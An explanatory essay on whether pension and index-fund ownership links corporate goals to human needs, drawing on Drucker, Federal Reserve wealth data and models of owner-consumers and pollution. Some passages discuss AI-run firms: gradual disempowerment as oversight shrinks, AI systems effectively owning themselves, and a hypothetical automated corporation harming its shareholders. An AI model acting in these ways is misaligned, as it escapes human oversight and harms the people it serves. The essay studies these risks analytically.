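# Whether household ownership through pension and index funds ties companies to human needs

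## The claim that savers stand behind corporations

Companies are commonly said to belong to their shareholders. Many of the largest shareholders are pension funds, which invest workers' retirement money, and investment funds, which pool the money of many households. Savers are the people who own company shares, either directly or through these funds. Some people draw the reassuring conclusion that a company's goals ultimately rest on human needs, since the company pursues profit and the profit goes to people saving for old age. By the same reasoning, if people own a company that orders work from AI systems, then people stand behind its instructions, however much of the work machines do.

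The blogger Scott Alexander briefly presented this argument, and expressed a doubt about it, in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). The essay begins with an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology improves human life, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but nearly everyone involved wants something other than profit for its own sake.

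Alexander then removes the people from the company. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying them and keeping the best, replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each change makes business sense. Next, an algorithm-controlled venture capital fund takes over the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If every company did the same, the economy would keep growing by all the usual measures without serving anyone.

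Alexander gives two reasons to think that mostly could not happen. The first is that the earliest corporations had to sell to people, the next ones sold to corporations that sold to people, and so on, so each company should trace back to some human customer. A steel company and a mining-robot company could conceivably trade only with each other forever, but nobody has a motive to finance such a loop. The second reason is similar but concerns owners. People put up the money for the first corporation, so even if it invests in a second and the second in a third, the holdings still trace back to people. Alexander therefore calls people "the stockholders of last resort", but adds in parentheses, "is this right?"

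Alexander also describes some ways the link could fail. If a hundred layers of companies separate a raw-materials firm from the nearest human, and each layer departs slightly from the purpose of the one before it, the last could end up very far from what the human wanted. (To use invented numbers, if each layer served 99 percent of the purpose handed to it, about 37 percent would survive a hundred layers.) People might also deliberately create a nonhuman owner, such as an automated charity that funds mathematics, though Alexander expects it to have only as much power as its share of the money, perhaps a tenth of a percent. The essay is openly speculative, and Alexander doubts that the future will look like this, because superintelligence would probably arrive before an economy could form around it.

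The stockholder argument traces where companies' money came from but doesn't establish who now decides what they do with it. Forty years earlier, the management writer Peter Drucker had made a claim about ownership in his own time. The subtitle of his 1976 book *The Unseen Revolution* announced that "pension fund socialism" had come to America. CAIA, an association of investment professionals, explains the phrase as ironic because workers in capitalist America were becoming the indirect owners of the means of production, contrary to Marx. In *Social Insecurity* (1977), the law professor Wilbur Leatherberry quotes Drucker's figures, which put employees' ownership through their pension funds at no less than 25 percent of the equity capital of American business, "more than enough for control", and projected that it would reach at least half by 1985.

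Drucker traced the change to General Motors, whose president, Charles Wilson, proposed a pension fund that would invest across the American economy. As Troy Media recounts, Wilson pointed to anthracite coal, which was the most profitable American industry in 1925 and was gone fifteen years later. A pension that depended on one industry could disappear with it. By Drucker's count, employers wrote 8,000 new plans on this model within a year, but growth was slower than the forecast. Fifteen years after the book, Drucker wrote in *The Governance of Corporations* that institutional investors, mainly pension funds, held close to 40 percent of the common stock of large American companies.

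Drucker's own book was unclear about whether this ownership amounted to control. Leatherberry reports Drucker as saying that the largest funds already controlled nearly all of the thousand largest corporations, with control defined as owning a third of the equity. Yet the economist Jean-Luc Migué, in *Pension Fund Socialism*, quotes Drucker's claim in the same book that pension funds had made the separation of ownership from control "final". Pension trustees saw their job as finding profitable investments and did not want board seats. Drucker feared that this would leave managers answerable to nobody, and proposed professional directors independent of management, as well as board members representing consumers and the new employee-owners.

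Leatherberry accepted that savers own the companies but disputed that they control them. A third of the votes could decide a company's affairs if cast as a block, but many separate funds would first have to pool them, and Leatherberry thought management was more likely to hold that kind of power than scattered trustees. *The New Investors*, a review of Drucker's book, likewise grants workers an "entitlement" to the funds but finds that the arrangement gives them no control of any kind. Drucker came to a similar view of single funds, writing in *The Daily Drucker* that even the largest American pension fund holds far too little of any one company to control it.

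In 2026 the claim is mostly about income. In *Larry Fink's 2026 Annual Chairman's Letter to Investors*, Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the largest asset manager (a firm that invests other people's money and usually votes the shares it buys for them), describes retirement saving as the way "workers become long-term owners of businesses". He warns that the gains from AI may go mainly to companies and those already invested in them. He asks for wider ownership and speaks hopefully of Trump Accounts, the new American investment accounts for children. Sarah Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, would give adults a similar stake in technology stocks. These proposals would pay people when companies do well, which is weaker than having companies do what people need. James McRitchie (2026), in *Ownership*, asks for both, and favors employee ownership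 because it could bring "a real voice" as well as capital income.

Savers' need for a pension can also protect companies from public control. Hera Hyeonseo Lee (2026) points out in *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* that American retirement savings depend disproportionately on about a dozen large technology firms, so any regulation that might lower those firms' value becomes politically difficult.

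### From a wage to a company's order

When a worker puts $200 of a month's pay into a workplace pension plan, the people who run the plan have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act in the interest of the worker and the plan's other beneficiaries. Jeffrey Sklansky notes in *The Work of Retirement* (2023) that pension and mutual funds bound by such duties have become the largest investors in the United States.

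What the worker owns depends on the type of plan. In a defined-contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), the worker has an account that rises and falls with its investments. In a defined-benefit plan, the worker has a promise of a set pension, and the employer must pay in more if the plan's investments do badly. Most American workers with pensions were in defined-benefit plans when Drucker wrote. Kirkus Reviews called them men and women "not of property, but of expectations", which describes workers in such plans almost exactly.

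Suppose the $200 goes into an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a published list, in proportion to their market value. If Alexander's battery company makes up 2 percent of the list by value, $4 of the month's saving goes into its shares. If the company is worth a trillion dollars, the worker has bought one 250-billionth of it. The company usually receives none of the $4, because the fund buys most of its shares from other investors on the stock exchange. A company raises money from its shares only when it issues new ones.

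A share is a set of rights in a company. Some are what economists call cash-flow rights: a portion of any dividend the board decides to pay, a portion of whatever remains if the company closes and has paid its debts, and the freedom to sell the share at a price that reflects expectations of these payments. Others are control rights, the power to vote on directors and on certain large decisions, such as a merger. A share carries no right to use the company's machines or give orders to its staff, and the blog post *The challenge (to unions) of pension fund 'socialism'* (2019), on Drucker's book, describes shareholders as owning shares and not companies.

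Index funds separate cash-flow rights from control rights. Dividends and price gains, less fees, pass through the fund to the worker's account. But the fund is the shareholder, so its asset manager ordinarily decides how to vote the shares. The exception is pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors decide how the fund votes its shares.

The same split between money and votes can arise when companies own each other. Suppose ten companies each own 10 percent of each of the other nine, and people own the remaining 10 percent of every company. When the companies pay dividends, a tenth goes to people at once and the rest goes to the other companies, which pay it out in turn until people have received all of it. But the managers of the other nine companies cast 90 percent of the votes at every shareholder meeting. Tracing the holdings back to humans, as Alexander does, therefore shows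 who has the final claim on the money but not who controls the votes.

Shareholders elect the board of directors, usually from candidates nominated by the sitting board. The board appoints the chief executive, sets the terms of their pay and approves the company's main goals. Suppose the battery company's board wants higher profits, and the chief executive turns this into a target of cutting the cost of each battery by a tenth. The purchasing department then tells an AI system to find a cheaper supplier of cathode material and negotiate a contract. This makes the company an institutional requester, meaning a company, fund or agency that orders work from AI systems. The order specifies price, quality and delivery dates. It doesn't mention the worker's retirement, which is connected to the order only through these steps.

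AI may take over some of those steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, argues that businesses will probably give AI systems a growing part in hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not. An AI system at the battery company could then decide that the company needs a new supplier and place the order with another AI system.

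Migué thought owners influence a company less by voting than by selling their shares. A small shareholder who studies a company and votes carefully does all the work and gets a tiny part of the benefit, so most do not bother. Selling is easier. When investors sell the shares of a badly run company, the price falls, which gives rival managers an opening to replace the current ones. Migué concluded that pension funds should have strengthened this discipline on managers, since they know more and have more at stake than the 25 million or so individual stockholders of the time. Index funds fit this account poorly, because they must keep holding the shares in their index.

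A pension fund can also act as a demanding owner. In *How Peter Drucker Revolutionized Canada's Public Sector Pension System*, Keith Ambachtsheer (2022) credits Drucker's book with inspiring the design of the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The plan's managers set out to hold the leaders of companies they invested in accountable for creating value. The teachers' federation and the provincial government, which jointly sponsor the plan, agreed not to meddle in its strategy. The design strengthened the fund's oversight of companies while deliberately reducing members' influence over the fund.

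### Four conditions

For corporate goals to rest on human needs by way of ownership, four things have to be true:

1. Most people own a meaningful stake in companies.
2. Their interests as owners match their needs.
3. Their wishes reach the board.
4. All of this lasts if AI-run firms come to hold much of the capital. (An AI-run firm is a company whose main decisions are made by AI systems, whoever legally owns it.)

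The size of a household's stake matters if owners have power in proportion to what they hold, as Alexander assumes for the mathematics charity. A household with $1 million in shares would then have a thousand times the influence of one with $1,000. A household with no shares would have no influence as an owner, though it may still have some as a customer or voter. *The challenge (to unions) of pension fund 'socialism'* notes that some pension schemes hold no shares and that in many countries coverage is skewed by class and gender. Even Fink says roughly 40 percent of Americans have no exposure to the capital markets.

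Even if people owned every share in equal parts, companies could still serve them badly, because a share price measures expected returns, not how well shareholders' needs are met. The worker with $4 in the battery company also needs a job and clean air, and the company might raise its share price by cutting jobs or polluting the air. Alexander describes an extreme case, an automated corporation whose goal is to maximize shareholder value. It might do things that kill many of its shareholders, because its goal doesn't include keeping them alive to enjoy that value.

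How much savers need to communicate to a company's board depends on what they want. If they want only higher returns, the threat of selling might be enough, as Migué argued, and they would hardly need votes. If they want something that lowers returns, such as less pollution at some cost to profit, the share price does not reflect that wish in the same way. Someone has to express it by voting or talking to the company's directors, and for most savers that is an asset manager.

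The condition that ownership lasts concerns both money and control. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a later essay by Alexander, sets out another writer's argument that once AI does all the work and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all capital will earn the same return. Savers as a group would then keep whatever share of wealth they started with. If AI-run firms instead built up capital faster than households did, the savers' share would shrink, even though every dollar could still be traced to some human investor long ago. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may effectively own themselves. They also describe a milder outcome, in which people continue to gain from growth through the capital they own while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Both possibilities depend on property rights continuing to hold, which *On Owning Galaxies*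 (2026) disputes.

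## Who owns company shares

Share ownership is fairly common in the United States, but the amounts people own are very unequal, so the number of owners alone doesn't show whether most people have a meaningful stake in companies.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has surveyed families about their finances every three years since 1989, and published the latest results in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Beren reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (2026) that 56 percent of families owned some stock in 2025, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58 percent in 2022.

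That count gives a family with $500 of stock in a 401(k) the same weight as one with $50 million. The survey's figures on directly held stock, which exclude funds, managed accounts and retirement accounts, show the range better. In 2025, 19 percent of families held shares directly. Their median holding was $30,000, but the mean was $524,300 because a few very large portfolios raise the average.

Among families that owned shares directly, the median value of their holdings had risen by 83 percent since 2022 after inflation, even though the proportion of families with direct holdings had fallen from 21 percent. Rising share prices explain part of the increase in the median. Beren adds that families with small holdings probably stopped owning shares directly, which would raise the median without making anyone richer. Direct ownership was still more common than in 2019, when 15.2 percent of families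 owned shares this way.

### Shares by wealth group

The Federal Reserve estimates how much each part of the population owns by combining the survey with national totals, using a method described in its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. Statisticians first make the two sources' definitions of wealth comparable. They then estimate each group's holdings for the quarters between surveys and forecast them for the quarters after the latest one. Finally, they divide the national totals among the groups in proportion to these figures. Households are grouped by their rank in net worth, which is everything they own minus their debts.

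The bottom half of households held 1.1 percent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The next 40 percent held 11.6 percent, which leaves about 87 percent for the top tenth.

Ownership is also concentrated within the top tenth. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* puts that group's holdings at $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, about 50 percent of the total. The next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion, or about 37 percent. If households could vote in proportion to these holdings, the richest 1 percent would have about as many votes as everyone else combined. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* shows that the richest 0.1 percent held $13.3 trillion in the same quarter,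 nearly half of the top 1 percent's holdings.

*$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) gives slightly more unequal figures for the second quarter of 2026: 88 percent for the top tenth, 11 percent for the next four tenths and 0.6 percent for the bottom half. The bottom half's share had been 1.1 percent for four quarters in a row, so a change in the Fed's estimates seems likelier than these households suddenly losing or selling almost half of their stake.

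Some of this inequality reflects age. People usually have little wealth early in their careers and the most just before they retire, so some households now in the bottom half will later leave it. Liverance calculates from the 2025 survey that 21.5 percent of all families had a net worth of at least $1 million, compared with 32.3 percent of families headed by someone aged 55 to 64. But wealth also varies widely within that age group. A family needed about $3.46 million to be in the top tenth of that group, compared with $2.54 million among families of all ages.

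Households in the middle of the distribution used to own a larger share of company stock. Eldar and Van Loo (2025), law professors who argue that broader ownership could lead companies to charge fairer prices, report in *Unequal Ownership* that the bottom 90 percent's share fell from around 22 percent to 11 percent after 2000, based on the same Fed series. The size of the fall seems to depend on the starting date. In the Fed's quarterly figures, the next 40 percent, who hold most of what the bottom 90 percent own, had 16.8 percent at the beginning of 2000 and 21.2 percent in the third quarter of 2002, during the slump that followed the dot-com boom. Their share in early 2026 was 45 percent below that peak but only 31 percent below its early 2000 level. Most of the decline had happened by 2017, and the share has stayed between 11 and 12.5 percent since then.

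Eldar and Van Loo note that the proportion of households that owned stock grew considerably over the same period, mostly because of retirement accounts. Many families acquired a small stake while the bottom 90 percent's share of the total shrank.

### What pensions change

The Fed's series on shares and mutual funds leaves out pension entitlements, which are households' claims on defined-contribution and defined-benefit plans. This is a serious gap for the argument that savers are the ultimate owners of companies, because many workers' only stake in companies is a pension.

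Pension wealth is more evenly spread than other shareholdings. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* covers households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth, which is the top 1 percent without its richest tenth. They held 10.6 percent of the money in defined-contribution plans in the first quarter of 2026. Based on the dollar figures above, the same group held about 27 percent of the shares and mutual funds outside pensions. These households are only 0.9 percent of all households, however, so their part of the pension money is still nearly twelve times an equal share.

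According to a calculation that Liverance reports from the 2025 survey, including retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share of all household stock from 88 percent to about 82 percent. The bottom 90 percent of households still hold only about 18 percent, up from 12 percent. The comparison is rough, because the 82 percent comes from the survey alone and the 88 percent from the Fed's combined accounts.

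The calculation counts stock in accounts, so it probably misses traditional defined-benefit pensions. It isn't obvious who should count as the owner of the shares in those plans. Suppose a city has promised a retired teacher $3,000 a month. If the plan's shares double in value, the teacher still gets $3,000, while the city, which has to cover any shortfall, can pay less into the plan. Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024) observe in *Who's Left to Tax?* that taxpayers could therefore be considered the real owners of the stock in public plans. Government plans held about three quarters of the stock in defined-benefit plans in 2022.

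### Retirement plans, foreigners and charities

Rosenthal and Mucciolo also divide American stock by type of holder, using Fed data for 2022. Their broader measure covers nearly all corporate stock, including stock in companies that don't trade on an exchange. Their narrower measure covers publicly traded stock and leaves out foreign stakes of 10 percent or more in a company.

| Holder | All US corporate stock | Publicly traded stock |
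|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | 42% | 32% |
| US retirement accounts | 27% | 34% |
| US taxable accounts | 27% | 28% |
| Others, including charities and endowments | about 4% | about 6% |

The table groups shares by the kind of account or investor that benefits from them. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three. An index fund can hold shares for savers in several of these rows, and its manager may vote all of those shares.

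In 1965, taxable accounts held 79 percent of American stock and retirement accounts held about 7 percent. The growth of retirement saving fits Drucker's description of a quiet change in ownership, but it fell well short of the forecast that pension funds would own at least half of American business by 1985. Rosenthal and Mucciolo's figures show that defined-benefit plans' share peaked in 1985 at 22 percent. Defined-contribution plans have held around 7 percent for the past four decades.

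Defined-benefit plans' share of all American stock has since shrunk to 7 percent. Individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people can open without an employer, now hold 11 percent, the largest part of retirement holdings. Most of the growth in IRAs came from workers who moved their balances out of employer plans when they changed jobs or retired. As a result, more savers gain or lose directly when share prices move, but the shares are also more scattered than they were in Drucker's day. Retirement accounts hold 34 percent of publicly traded stock. That would just pass Drucker's test for control, a third of the equity, if it were not divided among company plans, government plans and a great many individual accounts.

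Foreign ownership has grown even more, from 16 percent of all American stock in 1986 to 42 percent at the end of 2022. These owners vary widely. Rosenthal and Mucciolo give the examples of Siemens, a German company that might own an entire American subsidiary, and Norway's state-owned investment fund, which might hold a small stake in Apple. Foreign pension funds also count as foreign owners, so some of the 42 percent is held on behalf of savers in other countries.

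Foreign ownership weakens the link between American companies and American households. Rosenthal and Mucciolo cite research by the economists Andrew Atkeson, Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri, who found that rising corporate values had made a representative American household worse off because foreigners own so much of those companies.

Charities and endowments hold a small part of all company shares. These holdings may serve human needs by funding the work of institutions such as hospitals and universities, rather than by adding to household savings.

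### A $1 trillion rise in share values

Suppose share values rise by $1 trillion and the entire gain goes to American households, divided in the same proportions as in the Fed series that excludes pensions. The country has roughly 135 million households. The table uses proportions from the third quarter of 2025 for the top two groups and from the first quarter of 2026 for the others. Rounding leaves the total slightly below $1 trillion.

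| Wealth group | Share of stock outside pensions | Gain for the group | Average gain per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50% | $500 billion | $370,000 |
| Next 9% | 37% | $370 billion | $30,000 |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | $116 billion | $2,100 |
| Bottom half | 1.1% | $11 billion | $160 |

If the bottom half's share is 0.6 percent, as in the second-quarter 2026 figures, its average gain is only about $90. These averages also include the many families that own no stock and would get nothing.

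A gain of $1 trillion is small by recent standards. Household stock holdings rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Liverance. Divided in the table's proportions, that $10.7 trillion would give an average household in the bottom half about $1,700 and one in the top 1 percent about $4 million.

If the $1 trillion is spread over all household stock, including stock in retirement accounts, 82 percent of it goes to the top tenth of households. The bottom 90 percent get $180 billion instead of about $127 billion, which raises their average gain from roughly $1,050 to $1,480 per household.

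The 82 percent figure doesn't show how much of this gain would reach the bottom half, but it allows a generous upper limit. If the next 40 percent still got only 11.6 percent of the gain, the bottom half would get the remaining 6.4 percent, or about $950 per household, which is roughly a week's pay at $24 an hour. The true figure is probably much lower, because many households in the next 40 percent have large retirement accounts.

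Defined-benefit pensions would add little to these gains in the short run, because higher share prices mainly help the employers and taxpayers who back the plans. Higher prices could also make promised benefits more secure, which helps workers whose plans are underfunded.

The example also overstates the gain to American households by assuming that they receive all of it. Foreign investors own 32 percent of publicly traded stock, so if the $1 trillion came from a rise in the stock market, about $320 billion would go to them. The average gain in the bottom half, without pensions, would fall from $160 to about $110.

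Stocks are a growing part of household wealth, so it matters more how they are divided among households. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* reports that stocks made up 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the height of the internet boom in early 2000. A long rise in share prices widens the wealth gap between households that own a lot of stock and those that own little, even if nobody buys or sells a share.

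### Other pension systems

How many people own shares depends partly on how a country pays for retirement. Germany's state pension pays retirees mainly from the contributions of current workers. It spends this money almost as soon as it comes in, so it buys hardly any shares. A German worker with no other savings can have a reliable pension without owning a stake in any company.

Australia's system is closer to the one the argument from savers requires. Employers must pay 12 percent of most workers' wages into retirement accounts, called superannuation, and the funds invest much of the money in shares, so nearly every employee indirectly owns shares. The stakes are still unequal because contributions depend on pay. A surgeon who works for forty years will own far more than a cleaner who takes ten years off to raise children.

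In Norway, the state owns shares on behalf of the whole population. Its sovereign wealth fund invests the country's oil and gas revenue in companies and other assets abroad. Norwegians have no individual accounts in the fund and can't sell part of it. They benefit when the government spends some of the returns, and they can influence the fund by voting in elections. This spreads the benefits of ownership much more widely than private accounts do, but it relies on the government to connect the shares to people's needs.

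Many people own no shares in any of these ways. In poor countries, most workers have informal jobs with no employer pension, and few can afford to invest on their own. The proportion of people without shares is therefore probably much higher worldwide than in the United States, where 44 percent of families own none.

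## When owners' interests match people's needs

Even if every company did exactly what the savers who own it wanted, who benefited would depend largely on whether those owners had anything at stake in the company besides the value of their shares. They might buy its products, breathe its smoke or work for it.

### When all owners want the same thing

If a wheat company is too small to affect bread prices, farm wages or anything else in the economy, its decisions affect its shareholders only by changing what their shares are worth. One shareholder may eat a lot of bread, another may work on a farm and a third may be saving for a boat, but all three want the plan that makes the shares most valuable. Each can then spend the gains on something different.

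Risk could disturb this agreement, because a cautious owner may prefer a safe plan to a more valuable but riskier one. If people could insure against every possible event, the cautious owner could accept the risky plan and pay someone else to bear the risk. Real markets don't offer that much insurance, but *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (Hart, 1979) showed that shareholders still want their company to maximize its market value, as long as each company is negligible compared with the whole economy. *Portfolio Diversification, Market Power, and the Theory of the Firm* (Azar, 2017) points out that shareholders may disagree about how to maximize it, because the market doesn't put a price on every possible plan.

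Competition also keeps the price of wheat close to the cost of growing it, which benefits customers. When shareholders all agree for these reasons, it hardly matters to customers who owns the shares. A billionaire who owned the whole company would also want the most valuable plan, so customers would do just as well.

Ownership starts to matter when a company is large enough to influence prices or wages, or when it creates externalities, which are costs or benefits for people outside its dealings. According to Azar, Hart recognized that shareholders may not want the company to maximize its value if they are also its customers or own shares in other companies.

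### Owners who are also customers

When a large company raises its prices, a shareholder who buys its products gains as an owner and loses as a customer. Farrell (1985), in *Owner-consumers and efficiency*, studied which price such shareholders would choose. As Gans, Leigh and colleagues (2019) restate the result, owners unanimously vote for the competitive price only if each owner's share of the company equals their share of purchases from it.

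To see why, suppose a company sells Q units at price p, and each unit costs c to make. One household owns a share s of the company and buys a share b of its output, whatever the price. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent.

If the price rises by a dollar, the household pays about bQ dollars more for what it buys. The company collects about Q dollars more, but it also loses about eQ/p sales, each of which would have earned it p − c. The household receives a share s of the net change in profit. It wants the price to keep rising until the extra cost to it as a customer equals the extra income it gets as an owner:

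bQ = s[Q − (p − c)eQ/p]

Dividing both sides by sQ and rearranging gives the markup the household prefers, as a fraction of the price:

(p − c)/p = (1 − b/s)/e

Suppose customers buy Q = 100 − p units and each unit costs $20 to make. The elasticity is then p/(100 − p), and the formula becomes p − 20 = (1 − b/s)(100 − p). A household whose share of purchases equals its share of the company prefers a price of $20, which covers the cost. If its share of purchases is half its share of the company, it prefers about $46.70. If it buys almost nothing, it prefers a price near $60, which is what a profit-maximizing monopolist would charge.

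A household that buys a larger share of a company's output than it owns of the company would like a price below cost, because other owners would bear most of the loss. A company can't keep selling at a loss, so Gans and colleagues require it to at least break even. All of these households then want a price of $20.

Even a household whose share of ownership equals its share of purchases would lose from monopoly pricing. Raising the price from $20 to $60 costs customers $2,400 but adds only $1,600 to profits, because some people stop buying. The household gets back two thirds of what it loses. To come out ahead, its share of ownership would need to be more than one and a half times its share of purchases.

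Most American families own much less than that. Gans and colleagues found that in 2016 the highest-income fifth of families did 39 percent of the spending and held 89 percent of corporate equity. The table applies their figures to the example, assuming that each group buys the product in proportion to its total spending.

| Families by income | Share of spending | Share of equity | Preferred price | Effect of raising the price from $20 to $60 |
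|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 60% | 38% | 6% | $20 | −$819 |
| Next 20% | 23% | 5% | $20 | −$470 |
| Top 20% | 39% | 89% | about $49 | +$488 |

For every dollar the bottom 60 percent lose as customers, they get back about 11 cents as owners. The equity figures include private businesses but leave out shares in funds and retirement accounts. A rough adjustment for those accounts reduces the top fifth's share to 83 percent, which lowers its preferred price only to about $48.

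The example involves an extreme price increase, and market power has a milder effect on the economy as a whole. Gans and colleagues estimate that fully competitive markets would have raised the bottom 60 percent's share of income in 2016 from 19 to 21 percent and lowered the top fifth's from 64 to 61 percent.

Most families in the table want a price of $20, but shareholders vote by share, not by person. Suppose ten households each buy a tenth of the product. One of them owns 82 percent of the company, which is about the share of household stock that the top tenth holds when retirement accounts are included. The other nine own 2 percent each. These small owners want a price of $20 and would get it if each household had one vote, but voting by share gives the large owner the price it wants, about $57.

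Managers might compromise to avoid opposition. In Azar's model, they try to win as many votes as they can, so they weight each shareholder's interests according to how many shares that person owns. In the ten-household example, this would lower the price by only about 60 cents. Azar concludes that owners' interests as customers are unlikely to have much effect in most cases, because wealth is so unequal.

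Consumer cooperatives match ownership with purchases more closely, because customers own the business. Eldar and Van Loo give the example of grocery retailers that jointly own their wholesaler, which protects them from being overcharged. But cooperatives struggle to grow, because restricting ownership to customers makes it hard to raise money from investors.

### Pollution and other shared harms

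Pollution divides large and small owners in a similar way. Suppose a company in a country of 100 million people could clean up its smoke for $1 billion, and the cleaner air would be worth $30 to each person, or $3 billion in total. Someone who owned an equal share of the company, one hundred-millionth, would lose $10 in profit and gain $30. Someone with ten times as many shares would lose $100 for the same $30. A person without shares would gain $30 and lose nothing.

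The owner with an equal share wants the cleanup whenever its total benefits exceed its cost. Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem (2025) therefore conclude that such an owner agrees with a social planner, an imaginary official who counts everyone's gains and losses equally. Larger owners want less cleanup than the planner, while smaller owners may want more, since a person without shares would support spending $1 billion for only $1 million of benefits.

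If shareholders vote on pollution, the outcome depends on what Knowledge at Wharton's *How a Firm's Ownership Structure Dictates Its Pollution Footprint* calls the "weighted-median shareholder". This is the person who owns the middle share when all the shares are lined up from those in the smallest holdings to those in the largest. The model predicts more pollution when that owner has a large stake.

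The economist John Roemer saw shared harms as a possible reason to spread ownership more evenly. His 1991 paper is titled *Would Economic Democracy Decrease the Amount of Public Bads?* Public bads are the opposite of public goods, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Roemer's later *A Future for Socialism* gives pollution, global warming and arms sales to dictatorships as examples. Roemer argued that such harms often increase profits, so people who receive large profits have a reason to use their political influence to keep the harms going. If everyone received an equal share of the profits, nobody would have so much to gain.

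But equal ownership would also change what poorer people want. Families who now own no shares would start to lose some dividend income when the government makes companies clean up. The review estimates that dividing American profits equally would give each person about $6,000 a year, or $24,000 for a family of four, which is enough to affect how people vote. Spreading ownership should therefore reduce pollution where rich owners dominate politics, but it could increase pollution where the government already does what ordinary voters want, because those voters would be more willing to put up with it.

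### A worker whose job is automated

An insurance claims processor might earn $60,000 a year and have $100,000 in an index fund that holds the whole American stock market. These figures are invented, and the savings are set high, since many American families own no stock.

The processor's employer replaces 1,000 such workers with an AI system and saves $50 million a year after paying for it. If the whole market is worth $70 trillion, the processor owns about one 700-millionth of the employer. The processor's share of the extra profit is about seven cents a year.

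If so many companies automated jobs that all share prices rose by half, the processor's fund would gain $50,000, or ten months' pay. But the gain would come only once, while the lost wage would have continued every year. Spending 4 percent of the gain each year would provide $2,000. To replace the whole wage this way, the processor would have needed $3 million in shares before prices rose.

The processor may find another job, and automation may make insurance cheaper. If insurers compete hard, most of the savings will go to customers, but the shares the processor owns will gain less.

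Owning a broad fund also gives workers an interest in other people's jobs and pay. Eldar and Van Loo expect workers to support higher wages generally. They note that workers might want a raise at their own company and lower wages everywhere else, but a company's employees would own too little of it to change its policy alone. Higher pay elsewhere also puts pressure on their own employer and gives them better jobs to move to. In Azar's model, large employers similarly hold wages down less when ownership more closely matches who does the work.

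Workers may find it harder to unite against automation. An electrician whose job is safe gains from cheaper insurance and higher share prices when automation takes work from a claims processor. So even if workers controlled all the votes, they might approve automation that leaves some of them much worse off.

### Maximizing shareholder welfare

The owners discussed so far care only about their own money and surroundings. Hart later considered owners who also care about harm to others. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that companies should take these moral concerns into account. They ask why someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage wouldn't want a company they own to do the same.

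The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should generally make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, and leave good causes to individuals. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, because shareholders can donate the profits themselves. But people can't always repair a harm as cheaply as a company can avoid it. If shareholders worry about mass shootings, for example, having Walmart stop selling high-capacity gun magazines may be more effective than spending the profits on gun control.

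In one of their examples, a company can either earn $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage or earn $100 without polluting. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight between 0 (indifference) and 1 (as serious as lost profit). Avoiding the pollution costs $50 in profit, so a shareholder votes for the clean option if their weight is above 50/60, or five sixths.

The number of shares a person owns doesn't affect this choice, because Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible for damage in proportion to their stake. In the model of Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, large owners favor more pollution than small owners do because they weigh their lost profits against their own benefit from cleaner air. Whether concentrated ownership leads to more pollution therefore depends partly on whether large owners act from conscience or self-interest.

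Hart and Zingales also explain how a company could become dirty even if most of its shareholders would vote against it. Suppose a clean company is worth $100, and a buyer who cares only about money offers its shareholders $120 for all their shares. The buyer announces that if most of them sell, the rest will have to accept a price that values the company at $110. Each small shareholder knows their choice almost certainly won't decide the outcome, and makes more money by selling whether the takeover succeeds or fails. They all sell, and the buyer turns the company into a dirty one worth $150.

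A well-meaning buyer can't easily reverse this, because they would have to pay at least $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once it was clean. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency "amoral drift". They say changes in American takeover rules have made this kind of bid difficult, but the drift may continue because many boards and asset managers believe they have a legal duty to maximize value. Hart and Zingales recommend letting shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy.

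One objection is that managers could use vague moral goals as an excuse to serve themselves. Votes on specific policies would limit that, but Hart and Zingales concede that shareholders' moral views might differ too much for voting to produce a sensible result. In that case, maximizing market value could be the best practical rule. They also leave open what a company should do if a dirtier competitor would take its customers.

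Friedman's supporters would leave externalities to the government. Hart and Zingales answer that politics often works badly, and that some goals, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into regulations. But shareholder votes could affect politics. In a model from *Voting on Public Goods*, a 2025 presentation, these votes lead companies to provide more public goods, but the government then does less to encourage them. The presentation also warns of a political backlash, because voting by share gives wealthy people more influence.

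Eldar and Van Loo question whether the investors who hold most shares would support such policies. They find little evidence that asset managers want companies to sacrifice profit for lower prices or higher wages.

Hart and Zingales's proposal would do less for people without shares than the word "welfare" might suggest. The pollution in their model harms outsiders, who have no vote and would have to rely on shareholders' concern for them. If the owners of most shares count that harm at half its value, they choose the $150 and the pollution, even though the damage is greater than the extra profit.

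### Giving more people shares

Eldar and Van Loo propose broader ownership, which they say would return some of the profits from high prices and low wages to the people who pay those prices and earn those wages. If managers also considered their owners' interests as customers and workers, companies might charge less and pay more in the first place.

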